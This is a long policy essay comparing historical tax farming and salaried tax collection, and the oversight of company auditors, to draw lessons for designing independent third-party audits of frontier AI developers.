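The excise became the most admired tax service in eighteenth-century Europe. The historian John Brewer thought it came closer than any other government agency of its time to the sociologist Max Weber's idea of a bureaucracy, in which trained officials follow written rules. Sweeting (2018), in *Policing the Ports*, summarises the methods that Brewer described:

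- Applicants had to pass an examination in mathematics.
- The commissioners paid officers wages and pensions, so officers did not depend on fees from the people they taxed.
- The commissioners often moved officers to new districts to stop them becoming friendly with the locals.
- Officers kept detailed written records, and their superiors supervised and disciplined them.
- Officers who uncovered fraud or collusion received rewards.

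These methods reinforced one another. An officer visiting a brewery needed mathematics to work out how much beer was in a vat. He wrote down the result, and a supervisor could measure the vat again and compare the two figures. A brewer who wanted a low reading might have to bribe both men, then start again when a new officer arrived. Priks quotes Brewer's judgment that the "high probability of detection and punishment" discouraged idle officers.

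The brewer could not choose the officer, pay his wages or replace him for being strict. In these respects the excise resembled the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat and differed from nearly all current plans for AI audits. Besides paying salaries, the excise kept a small bounty for exposing corrupt dealings as well as tax evasion.

All this took a large staff. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the fiscal military state* note that the excise employed a third of all government officials by 1725 and had divided the country into 53 areas by 1770. By 1783, Britain had more customs and excise officers than Anglican clergymen.

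The system was also hard on the officers. Thomas Paine, later famous for his revolutionary pamphlets, worked for the excise and campaigned for higher pay. In *Case of the Excise Officers*, he complained that salaries stayed the same while prices rose, whereas a craftsman could charge more for his work. The excise deliberately posted officers away from home, far from relatives who might have helped them in hard times. This kept them from doing favours for friends, but it left them poorer and so gave them more reason to take bribes from strangers.

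### Salaries did not always bring good officers

Direct collection could go badly, as it did in the English customs service. Senior customs posts often went to men who drew the income and stayed away from work, and merchants found the officers easy to bribe. Smugglers landed tea, silk and tobacco in coves and on beaches, often with the support of people living nearby. The historian Patrick O'Brien, whom Sweeting quotes, found no evidence that the government taxed a larger share of imports until the navy and the militia joined in after 1793.

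The customs service and the excise both worked for the same state and relied on officials, so the difference between them must have had other causes. One was management, and another was that the customs had a harder job, because ships could avoid the ports where officers were waiting, while breweries stayed in one place.

Sweeting argues that historians have judged the customs too severely. He draws on a manuscript by William Musgrave, an eighteenth-century customs reformer, which records what London and 72 other English and Welsh ports collected, spent and sent to the Treasury. Much of the missing money had legally gone back to merchants. Britain repaid much of the import duty on goods that merchants shipped abroad again, and between 75 and 80 per cent of the tobacco from Chesapeake went on to Ireland or mainland Europe. A port that collected £100 and repaid £70 could send at most £30 to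 London, even if every officer was honest.

Customs receipts later rose fastest at ports such as Bristol, Liverpool and Hull, which served growing industrial areas. These ports needed relatively few officers, while ports in the south and east kept large staffs to chase smugglers. Sweeting concludes that economic growth did more than bureaucratic reform to increase the customs revenue sent to the Treasury.

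For the same reason, it is hard to credit officials with the growth of English revenue as a whole. According to figures from the historian Niall Ferguson that Priks cites, Charles II had 2.7 times as much revenue in the 1670s as his father, Charles I, had half a century earlier. Government revenue reached about eight times Charles I's level by the 1720s and about eleven times by the 1770s.

Some of the first increase came while private farmers still collected the customs or the excise. The excise was also a new tax, introduced by Parliament in 1643. After 1689 a series of wars drove up tax rates, with customs duties rising especially steeply in the 1690s and 1700s, and trade expanded too. Unlike the Punjab experiment, there was no comparison group to show how much tax farmers would have collected over the same period.

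Still, the excise, the better-run service, brought in most of the revenue for much of the eighteenth century. Brewer argues that this was because the government could rely on it to tax an unwilling population more heavily. Even if good officials account for only part of the rise in revenue, they probably made heavy taxes possible, though taxpayers may not have considered that an improvement.

### Why France took another century

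White argues that France was late to take tax collection in-house because the Crown found it difficult to supervise employees and expensive to borrow, two problems that England had reduced earlier. An earlier version of White's study adds that the Crown could not easily absorb sudden drops in revenue. A tax farmer helped with all three problems, at least in an ordinary year.

The French Crown tried direct collection several times. Jaaidane describes two periods, from 1709 to 1714 and from 1721 to 1726, when war or John Law's bankruptcy had ruined the Crown's finances. Officials also learned to keep better accounts. From 1716, the receivers who handled direct taxes, such as those on land, had to record every receipt and payment in a daily book and send a copy to the finance ministry every two weeks. In 1721 the government extended the daily books to the taxes of the General Farms.

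Five years later, however, the Crown leased those taxes out again. Better accounts had made supervision easier, but they did not provide a source of cheap loans. White's two explanations are hard to separate in France because the Crown needed both easier supervision and cheap loans before it could manage without the company.

Meanwhile, the company came to look more like a government department. It had a clear hierarchy and auditors in each district to check its employees. By about 1788, royal officials were auditing the farmers too. So the private company the revolutionaries abolished already worked much like the bureaucracy that replaced it.

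Officials who collected taxes could be almost as independent of the king as tax farmers were. The receivers of direct taxes had bought their posts, which made them hard to dismiss, and they lent the king money against future receipts. Necker tried and failed to replace them with a single treasury, and the sale of such posts ended only in 1791.

### Riots in Holland and "tax ferrets" in America

Dutch tax farmers should have been among the least objectionable in Europe. They bid for small leases, each covering one district and usually lasting six months or a year. Representatives of other cities watched the auctions in Holland to prevent fraud. According to research that Johnson and Koyama quote, the farmers' profits were probably modest, especially in the seventeenth century.

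In early summer 1748, towards the end of a war with France, crowds in several Dutch provinces attacked tax farmers. The riots spread from the north to Haarlem, Leiden and Amsterdam, where people broke into the farmers' houses and threw their belongings into the canals. The authorities in Amsterdam hanged some of the ringleaders, but the province of Holland quickly abolished tax farming, and salaried collectors took over in 1750.

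Holland took tax collection in-house to restore order, without new evidence that officials would collect more money. The taxes fell on everyday goods such as food and fuel, and households that resented them could blame the private citizens who profited. Competition had limited the tax farmers' profits, but the public still didn't accept them. An AI auditor could face a similar problem after a disaster. If the public believed a company had bought its approval, proof that the fee was reasonable might not help the auditor much.

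Legitimacy also mattered in the United States, where Parrillo found that legislators chose to pay officials salaries partly because people obey an official more readily if he gains nothing by punishing them. In the late nineteenth century, state and local governments hired private investigators to find property that owners had not declared for tax. These "tax ferrets" earned a bounty on what they found. Tax Notes (2022) reports that they raised some extra revenue, but critics accused them of making honest taxpayers less willing to pay.

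The critics could have been right even if the ferrets did their work well. In an invented example, taxpayers voluntarily pay 1,000 and the ferrets recover another 20. If resentment then reduces voluntary payments by 3 per cent, the state loses 30 and ends up 10 worse off. The size of the real effect is unknown. The bonuses in Punjab did not provoke such resentment, but those collectors were already officials, and most owners' tax bills had not gone up.

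### The Ottoman attempt of 1840

The Ottoman government tried to replace tax farming all at once. In November 1839 the new sultan, Abdülmecid, issued a decree that promised fairer government and condemned tax farming. In 1840 the government began sending salaried collectors to the provinces.

Revenue fell well short of what the government needed, and by 1842 the government had brought back tax farming. The new collectors often knew little about their districts, and the former tax farmers and local notables, who knew more, had no interest in helping them. The tithe on crops was especially awkward to collect because someone had to estimate each harvest and then store or sell the grain. Tax farmers went on collecting tithes in much of the empire until its last years.

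The sultans could reform their tax system more freely than French kings, as Balla and Johnson argue, but the events of 1840 show that they could do little with that freedom without trained staff and reliable information. England had inherited a working customs administration from its tax farmers in 1671, while the scattered Ottoman tax farmers had nothing similar to hand over. A government that banned private AI audits before it had its own evaluators would be closer to the Ottoman position than the English one.

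In Morocco, the pressure to change tax collection came from abroad. Jaaidane explains that the qaids, who governed the countryside, owed the sultan a fixed sum and lived on the taxes and fines they collected. They also served as judges, so they could imprison the people they taxed. After a war with Spain in 1860, Morocco had to borrow to pay reparations, and its foreign debts kept growing. Spain and Britain sent controllers to make sure Morocco repaid them, which prepared the way for a colonial administration. France ruled most of the country from 1912, and by independence in 1956 civil servants had replaced the qaids as tax collectors.

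### America's private debt collectors

Some governments have since moved slightly back toward private tax collection. In *Tax Farming*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Stella (1992) considered whether developing countries should revive the practice. Stella judged its supposed efficiency "largely illusory", but thought private firms might suit some parts of tax administration.

The United States has hired private firms to collect overdue federal taxes three times since the 1990s. The firms earn a commission on what they collect, so their contract is closer to a share contract. They are not tax farmers, because they pay the government no rent. They can call taxpayers and offer payment plans, but cannot seize property.

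The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost money on its first two attempts to use private firms to collect tax debts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service's Private Tax Debt Collection Program* reports that five firms collected $3.1 million between October 1996 and January 1997, while the programme cost $21.1 million. That cost included what the IRS gave up by diverting staff from other work. A second programme, which ended in 2009, made a net loss of $4.5 million. The Government Accountability Office says the IRS cancelled these programmes partly because they cost more than they brought in, or because its own staff could do the work more cheaply.

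Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2015 requiring the IRS to try again. Results since then have been much better, according to the *Fiscal Year 2025 Biannual Independent Assessment of Private Collection Agency Performance* (2024) by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration. Between April 2017 and March 2024, the IRS gave private firms 7.6 million accounts with $64.9 billion in debt. The firms collected about $2.45 billion, or 3.8 per cent. The programme cost $789 million, including $406 million in commissions, which left the government with about $1.66 billion.

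Collecting each dollar therefore cost about 32 cents. The true figure may be higher, since an earlier TIGTA audit, *The IRS Private Debt Collection Program Has Not Effectively Reported All Program Costs* (2022), criticised the agency's accounting. But the IRS had not been actively pursuing these debts, often because it lacked the staff, so collecting them at this cost was still a net gain if they would otherwise have gone uncollected.

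Under the contracts that began in 2021, 8.5 per cent of taxpayers paid something if their debt was no more than three years old when a firm received it, compared with 2.2 per cent if it was older. TIGTA suggests the IRS could improve the programme by handing over debts sooner. But some taxpayers with newer debts might have paid without a call from a private collector, and the government would then be paying commission for nothing. A House committee made much the same complaint about John Sanborn in 1874.

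The firms seem to have mostly behaved well. TIGTA's auditors listened to 100 randomly chosen calls and found that the collectors followed the rules 97.8 per cent of the time. They also found that the firms had miscategorised ten incidents in which collectors may have illegally revealed a taxpayer's debt to someone else. The firms dealt largely with people who might struggle to defend themselves. According to GAO, most of the taxpayers owed $5,000 or less, and among individuals who had filed tax returns, generally more than half reported incomes of $50,000 or less, were single or had no dependants. Since 2019, a law has excluded some of the poorest from the programme.

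These results depended on supervision by the state. The IRS reviewed the firms regularly and made 88 recommendations in fiscal year 2023, and TIGTA checked both the firms and the IRS. TIGTA found, for example, that the IRS did not readily track whether firms' employees who failed a background check immediately lost access to taxpayers' data.

Part of the money the firms collect pays for more IRS collection staff, but the agency's capacity can still shrink quickly if the government cuts its workforce. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. Auditing tax returns is different work from chasing old debts, but that one-year fall was larger than everything the private firms collected in the first seven years of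 the current programme.

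## Which rules made private agents behave better?

Most states used private tax collectors for centuries before replacing them, and tried to control them with rules in the meantime. Few of these rules left clear evidence of their effect, because rulers usually applied a new rule everywhere at once and their accounts seldom recorded what taxpayers lost. The evidence is better on rules for company auditors, who, like most AI auditors, work for the firms they check.

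### Nero's edict

In AD 58, after repeated complaints about tax farmers, the emperor Nero thought of abolishing every indirect tax in the empire. The historian Tacitus writes in his *Annals* that senators talked him out of it, warning that the empire could not survive without the revenue. Nero issued an edict instead:

- Officials had to publish the terms of each tax, which had been secret until then.
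- A tax farmer who had let a claim lapse could not revive it after a year.
- Magistrates had to hear complaints against tax farmers before other cases.

A merchant who knew the terms could tell when a collector overcharged him. The time limit would have protected people from demands for old debts if they had lost their receipts. Priority in court mattered because a slow case could cost more than the overcharge, as Sicilian growers found under Verres.

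Tacitus adds that the edict contained other fair provisions, which people obeyed for a short time and then ignored. But its ban on the "fortieth" and the "fiftieth", two charges that tax farmers had invented, still held when he wrote, about sixty years later. Perhaps this ban lasted because any merchant could tell when it was broken.

An inscription from Ephesus, dated AD 62, sets out the customs law of the province of Asia, so the authorities published the terms of at least one tax. It does not show whether publishing them reduced what merchants there paid.

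Modern rules on publication can fail too. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers who used AI hiring tools to publish yearly audits of them for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law left employers to judge whether it covered their software, and an AI developer that chooses its own redactions has a similar freedom.

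### Guarantors and written codes

Roman tax companies had to name guarantors and pledge land, which the state could seize if the companies failed to pay. Guarantors had good reason to check that a tax farmer could afford his bid, but no reason to stop him overcharging taxpayers, since overcharging made him more likely to pay the state.

Even the treasury could not always rely on the pledges. In 61 BC the company that had leased the right to collect Asia's taxes told the Senate that it had bid too much and asked for a lower price. Cicero privately thought the request shameless but supported it to keep the tax farmers as political allies. Julius Caesar cut the price by a third in 59 BC, so the state bore the loss instead of the guarantors.

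France tried to control its tax farmers with detailed codes. Colbert's ordinances of 1680 covered the taxes on salt and drink, and another in 1681 set common rules for all the tax farms. These ordinances brought scattered laws together and specified the procedures, the penalties and the courts that heard disputes. This made it clearer what tax farmers were buying and what taxpayers owed.

The codes also wrote harsh rules into law. The salt ordinance required people in the most heavily taxed provinces to buy one minot of salt, roughly 50 kilograms, for every 14 people each year.

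No one seems to have measured whether tax farmers overcharged less after 1681. The ordinances also cannot explain the great rise in revenue from the tax farms under Colbert, because most of it came before 1675.

### Shared profits and longer leases

In 1780 Necker's new lease with the General Farms gave the Crown half of any profits above an agreed level, so it could share in a good year without having to predict one.

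In the invented lease described earlier, a farmer paid 100, collected 130 and spent 15, leaving a profit of 15. If the state takes half of any profit above 5, it receives another 5. But if the farmer claims to have spent 25, his profit appears to be only 5 and he pays nothing extra. The state therefore has to check his costs as well as his takings. Profit sharing also halves what he gains from overcharging, but it halves his reward for honest work too.

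The effect of Necker's clause is hard to isolate. In the same year he moved the drink taxes and the income from royal lands to separate administrations, so the company's results before and after 1780 cover different taxes.

In 1695 the Ottoman government sold life leases on tax farms because the treasury was short of money after years of war. Buyers paid a large sum at the start and then a yearly rent. The government also hoped that a tax farmer who kept a district for life would take better care of it than one who might lose it the following year.

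Suppose overcharging brings a tax farmer an extra 20 this year but drives away enough growers to reduce his takings by 4 in every later year. He gains 20 if this is his last year, but if he expects another ten, he will lose 40 later and does better not to overcharge.

But many holders of life leases lived in Istanbul and sublet their districts for short terms. A subcontractor with a one-year lease still gained 20 by overcharging. The holder had a reason to stop him but had to watch him from far away, the same problem the sultan had faced. The leases raised cash, but there is little evidence on whether they made life easier for taxpayers.

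### Inspecting company auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely checked one another's work. After the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. A levy on public companies and stockbrokers pays for the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

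The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the auditors' working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the serious failures it finds, but it publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm has not fixed the problems within a year.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so auditors can lose a client by being strict. But the inspections raise the chance that somebody discovers a poor audit.

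In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once inspections of audit firms began. The more investors trust a company's figures, the more strongly its share price should react to an unexpected profit or loss. Inspections reached audit firms at different times, and companies' financial years ended in different months, so the researchers could compare companies already affected by inspections with those not yet affected. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises after inspections began.

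The evidence that inspections made accounts more credible is good, but investors might have trusted inspected auditors more than they deserved. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, looked at auditors' decisions instead. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but auditors who cared only about keeping their fees would have had little reason to issue such warnings.

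In 2022 the board gained access to two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that it had never inspected. It examined eight of their audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. The sample is tiny, but the share of audits with serious deficiencies across all firms that year was about 40 per cent.

Inspections may benefit honest companies too. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) used the board's inspections abroad to show that companies with more credible accounts could raise more money and invest more. A careful AI developer might also gain from an audit that customers trusted.

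Inspections have not made poor audits rare. In 2024 the board found serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits it examined, and in 20 per cent of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the share of all audits with serious deficiencies is probably lower.

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff also cheated on the inspections by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. People who worked at the board or had recently left it helped them. The staff used the lists to review and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training tests. Engineers in Gujarat prevented such preparation by arriving unannounced.

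Strict oversight can also reduce the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the 2002 reforms. Those that left tended to do worse work, so their departure probably raised standards. Similar exits could do more harm in AI, which has far fewer auditors.

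### The board in 2026

The PCAOB's position is less secure than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The PCAOB's budget that year was about $400 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the board had adopted a strategy running to 2030, so it evidently expects to continue.

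The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each audit firm's internal assessments to find risky clients and accounts, which could let them examine more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, presents this as an attempt to return to the purpose Congress created the board for. But firms may be less candid in their assessments if they know inspectors will use them.

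The audit firms will have a say in the changes. The PCAOB invited their practitioners to join an advisory council on inspections, along with investors, academics and other regulators. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reported that the board also planned to consider narrow revisions to its new quality-control standard after people complained about the cost. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board planned to close the office that represents investors.

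*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results in the board's August 2026 reports on the six largest firms. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits or become more lenient. An outsider would need repeat inspections of the same audits to tell which. An inspector of AI auditors could come under similar pressure, and its work would be harder for the public to judge.

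### Making companies change auditors

Many countries try to stop auditors from getting too close to the companies they audit by requiring a change of audit firm, or of the partner in charge, after a fixed period. Italy has required changes of firm since 1975. The European Union generally requires one after ten years, although countries can allow a company to keep its auditor for up to 20 years if it puts the contract out to tender. The United States requires only a change of lead partner, every five years. The PCAOB considered compulsory changes of firm in 2011, but the House voted to forbid them and the board dropped the idea.

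Rotation reduces what an auditor can lose by being honest. The invented AI auditor who skipped over a missed safety test was protecting $500,000 in future fees, say $100,000 a year for five years. An honest report had a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, while a dishonest one carried an expected penalty of $100,000. The auditor therefore gains from dishonesty while more than two years of fees remain, but does better by being honest in the final year. Near the end of a contract, the auditor also knows that a successor will soon look through the files.

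In China, accounting firms must rotate their audit partners. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied this rule in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, using records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft profits. They found that auditors made more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

Changing the whole audit firm has less convincing results. In Italy, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that new auditors worked about 17 per cent more hours in their first year but charged about 16 per cent less. They later raised their fees by more than the original discount. The quality of the accounts, judged by how much profits depended on unusual accounting adjustments, was lower in the first three years than later.

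Gujarat limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same factory, yet false reports were still common. An auditor who must leave one client still wants work from others, and those clients may prefer a lenient auditor. Rotation would be even less effective in frontier AI, where five auditors might rotate among the same six developers. Each new auditor would also need months to learn about the developer. Rotating the individuals who lead the audits, rather than the firms, would preserve more of that knowledge and might bring most of the benefit.

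### An inspector and four levels of assurance

The most detailed plan for private AI audits borrows heavily from company auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit AI auditors, set standards subject to government approval, and fine them or revoke their credentials for serious violations. It could check an audit by having a second team repeat the work with the same access.

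The new body would pay more than a government agency does so that it could compete for experts. To make capture harder, it would draw money from several sources, give several governments a say in appointing its board, and reserve many board seats for people from outside both AI and auditing.

The plan also calls for each report to state, on a four-level scale, how much confidence a reader should place in it. An auditor who spent three weeks testing one model could not imply that the whole company was safe. The paper gives cost estimates but stresses that they are very uncertain.

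| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Obvious dangers and missing safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and selective test results | Secret systems and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself |
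| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Even small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of its tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff in several departments. The third level adds full access to the models and continuous monitoring. The fourth is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between hostile countries.

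The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it estimated that auditors could already provide the first level and might manage the second by mid-2026. It said the third was possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if developers and governments invested enough.

Auditors at every level would face what the paper calls an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is safe while a riskier model runs inside the company, or approve a system whose filters change the next week. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole and that approvals lapse when something important changes.

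*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the law professor Gabriel Weil published by AI Frontiers, argues that a public body able to judge private verifiers would need the same expertise that the government lacked when it turned to them. This objection applies to any inspector, but an inspector would need fewer experts than the auditors. If auditing six developers took 60 people, repeating a fifth of the work would take about 12. Those people would still have to be as good as the auditors, and the paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full time for specialist evaluators.

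The plan is also weakest on payment. It lets developers pay for their own audits at the two levels it recommends for now, and requires another source of money only at the third. The paper warns that payment by developers could turn audits into "rubber stamping". It discusses payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

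Company auditing rules limit how much of a firm's fees can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent. An AI auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each. The paper concedes that the limit may have to be higher in AI. Auditors could also stay below the limit by taking on smaller companies as clients.

Many of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers could gain business if governments adopted the plan.

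### Insurance in place of a hired auditor

Weil would replace the hired auditor with an insurer. Developers would have to buy insurance against the harm they might cause, and the insurer would examine their safety practices before setting a price. It could hire the same experts as an IVO. An insurer that missed a danger would have to pay for the damage, while one that exaggerated dangers would lose customers to cheaper rivals.

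Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because badly wired buildings were costing them money. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust. But a cyberattack by an AI model may hurt people who never bought anything from its developer.

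An insurer resembles a tax farmer more than a hired auditor does. It receives a fixed premium and keeps whatever is left after paying claims. That gives it a reason to look for danger, but also to resist paying victims. Courts and insurance regulators would have to deal with that resistance.

The main objection is that some catastrophes would be too large for an insurer to pay for. Suppose a policy covers up to $5 billion, and a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, and the premium has to cover all of it. If the developer also has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage rises by $1 billion, but the premium rises by only about $5 million because the insurer can't lose more than $5 billion. A safeguard that removed this second risk would be worth $1 billion a year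 to society but would save the developer only about $5 million.

Weil accepts this limit and suggests several additions. Insurers could be required to disclose their risk assessments and held accountable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do for nuclear accidents, and the government could cover part of the largest losses. Courts could impose heavy damages after a near miss.

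Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary claims, such as better security and closer monitoring, would help prevent catastrophes. This seems right for the break-in at Hugging Face. It is less clear for biological weapons, because a developer could greatly reduce claims over stolen data or bad advice without making its models less useful to a terrorist.

Insurers may also struggle to price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. He adds that they could charge more when an AI developer is hard to assess. But having money at stake has not always made insurers careful. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities without enough capital to pay for them, and the American government had to rescue it.

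Insurance policies written specifically for AI are still uncommon, according to *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* in Insurance Business. The article quotes the view that compulsory audits would help insurers offer clearer cover, because the risk would have been verified. Insurance might then depend on the audits it was supposed to replace, but auditors would have a client, the insurer, that lost money if they were too lenient.

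### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign auditors to companies.

A small levy on developers would raise the money. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for IVO assessments would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. A levy of 0.1 per cent of that spending would raise $3.3 million, roughly the cost of an audit at the third level.

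However, the fee scheme would be voluntary. The most careless developers would have the least reason to join, and others might leave if the clearinghouse proved strict. A compulsory levy would solve this but would need more support in Congress.

Officials could also misuse the power to choose auditors, for instance by sending a hostile one to a company the president disliked. According to the proposal itself, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. Drawing auditors by lot from a qualified group would protect developers from officials, as well as the public from developers. However, the group might be very small for specialised work such as biological testing, and developers would worry about an auditor taking their secrets to a rival.

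South Korea's regulator has long assigned auditors to some companies, particularly troubled ones. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that these companies relied less on accounting judgments that make profits look better than companies that chose their own auditor did. Troubled companies differ from healthy ones, so the comparison is imperfect. Since 2020, many listed companies have had to accept an assigned auditor for three years after choosing their own for six. The company still pays the fee, so the Korean system resembles only half of the American proposal.

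The United States nearly adopted a similar rule for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new complex security. The final law required regulators to study the idea first. They never put it into practice, so issuers still choose who rates them.

### What the current schemes contain

Most current AI schemes restrict financial ties between auditors and developers, and some let officials remove a bad auditor. None appears to require insurance or regular changes of auditor, and none pools the fees. New York's RAISE Act is weaker than any scheme in the table because it leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer, as *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues. Singer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that California also needs a stronger assessment system.

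The White House accord has even fewer rules for auditors than the state laws do. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about the accord, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does not seem to answer the question.

| Scheme | Limits on ties to the developer | Power to remove a bad auditor | Official access to the auditor's work | Assigned auditor |
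|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No shared financial interests or payment by results | None in the audit clause | Redacted report; no explicit right to the full one | No |
| California SB 813 | No payment by results | Agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation | Yearly report on methods and funding | No |
| California AB 1405 | No auditing of its own work; 12-month gap for the client's former staff | Agency can strike an auditor off the register | Agency can investigate | No |
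| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | No shared financial interests or payment by results | None in the audit clause | Unredacted copy of anything redacted for publication | No |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (bill) | IVO must be independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding | Government can withdraw its licence | Full report and supporting materials on request | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Unclear | Department approves IVOs; power to remove them unclear | Unclear | No |
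| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators must be independent | No licence to withdraw | Findings go to the AI Office | Normally no, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| White House accord | Unclear | None stated | Unclear | No |

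## Could governments check frontier AI themselves?

Most plans for supervising private auditors need a public body that can tell a good audit from a bad one. A government that could build such a body might use it to test frontier models directly, as Britain and the United States already do on a small scale. Supporters of private verification doubt that any government could test them well enough or soon enough.

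### The case for private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield makes the argument most directly in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She says the American government should license private verifiers instead of just giving its own testing centre more money because "the tests don't exist yet". Testers can attack a model and learn a lot, but nobody can say how much testing is enough to call it safe. Somebody has to invent the methods, then reinvent them as models improve. Hadfield points out that tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and very little into overseeing it. The best independent testers are a few small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and licensing would bring them investment and staff.

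In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out an early version of this idea. The government would set the goals for these private regulators. It might require that no model help an amateur make a nerve agent. The private regulator would choose how to test for this and could change its method without waiting for a new law.

The sums support Hadfield's point about money. Congress gave the American testing centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for IVO assessments would spend more than 300 times that amount on AI in a year. Fees from developers could grow with the industry, while an agency has to ask Congress for every increase.

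Competing verifiers could also try different methods on a hard problem, whereas a single agency that chose a poor method would test every model badly. But a developer would normally hire only one verifier, which limits this benefit. Suppose each verifier catches 70 per cent of dangerous flaws, independently of the others. Two verifiers testing the same model would together catch 91 per cent, but a single verifier would still catch only 70 per cent.

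A private verifier might also be more neutral than the government. In June 2026 the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, then its most capable public model, days after its release. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. Hadfield complains that nobody neutral could settle the dispute. This is a good reason not to leave all testing to officials, although officials might not have trusted a verifier that Anthropic had chosen and paid.

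Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Fathom's IVO model is similar. Ball lists Fathom as one of his three affiliations, and Hadfield calls its staff her colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. However, Fathom says it is funded by philanthropy and takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

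Bova and colleagues offer some independent support. In their model, a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is can regulate companies directly or rely on private auditors. The auditors do much better at reducing danger without holding up harmless work. However, paying auditors well has less effect when about ten firms dominate the AI market than when 50 equal firms compete, and frontier AI has fewer than ten leading developers.

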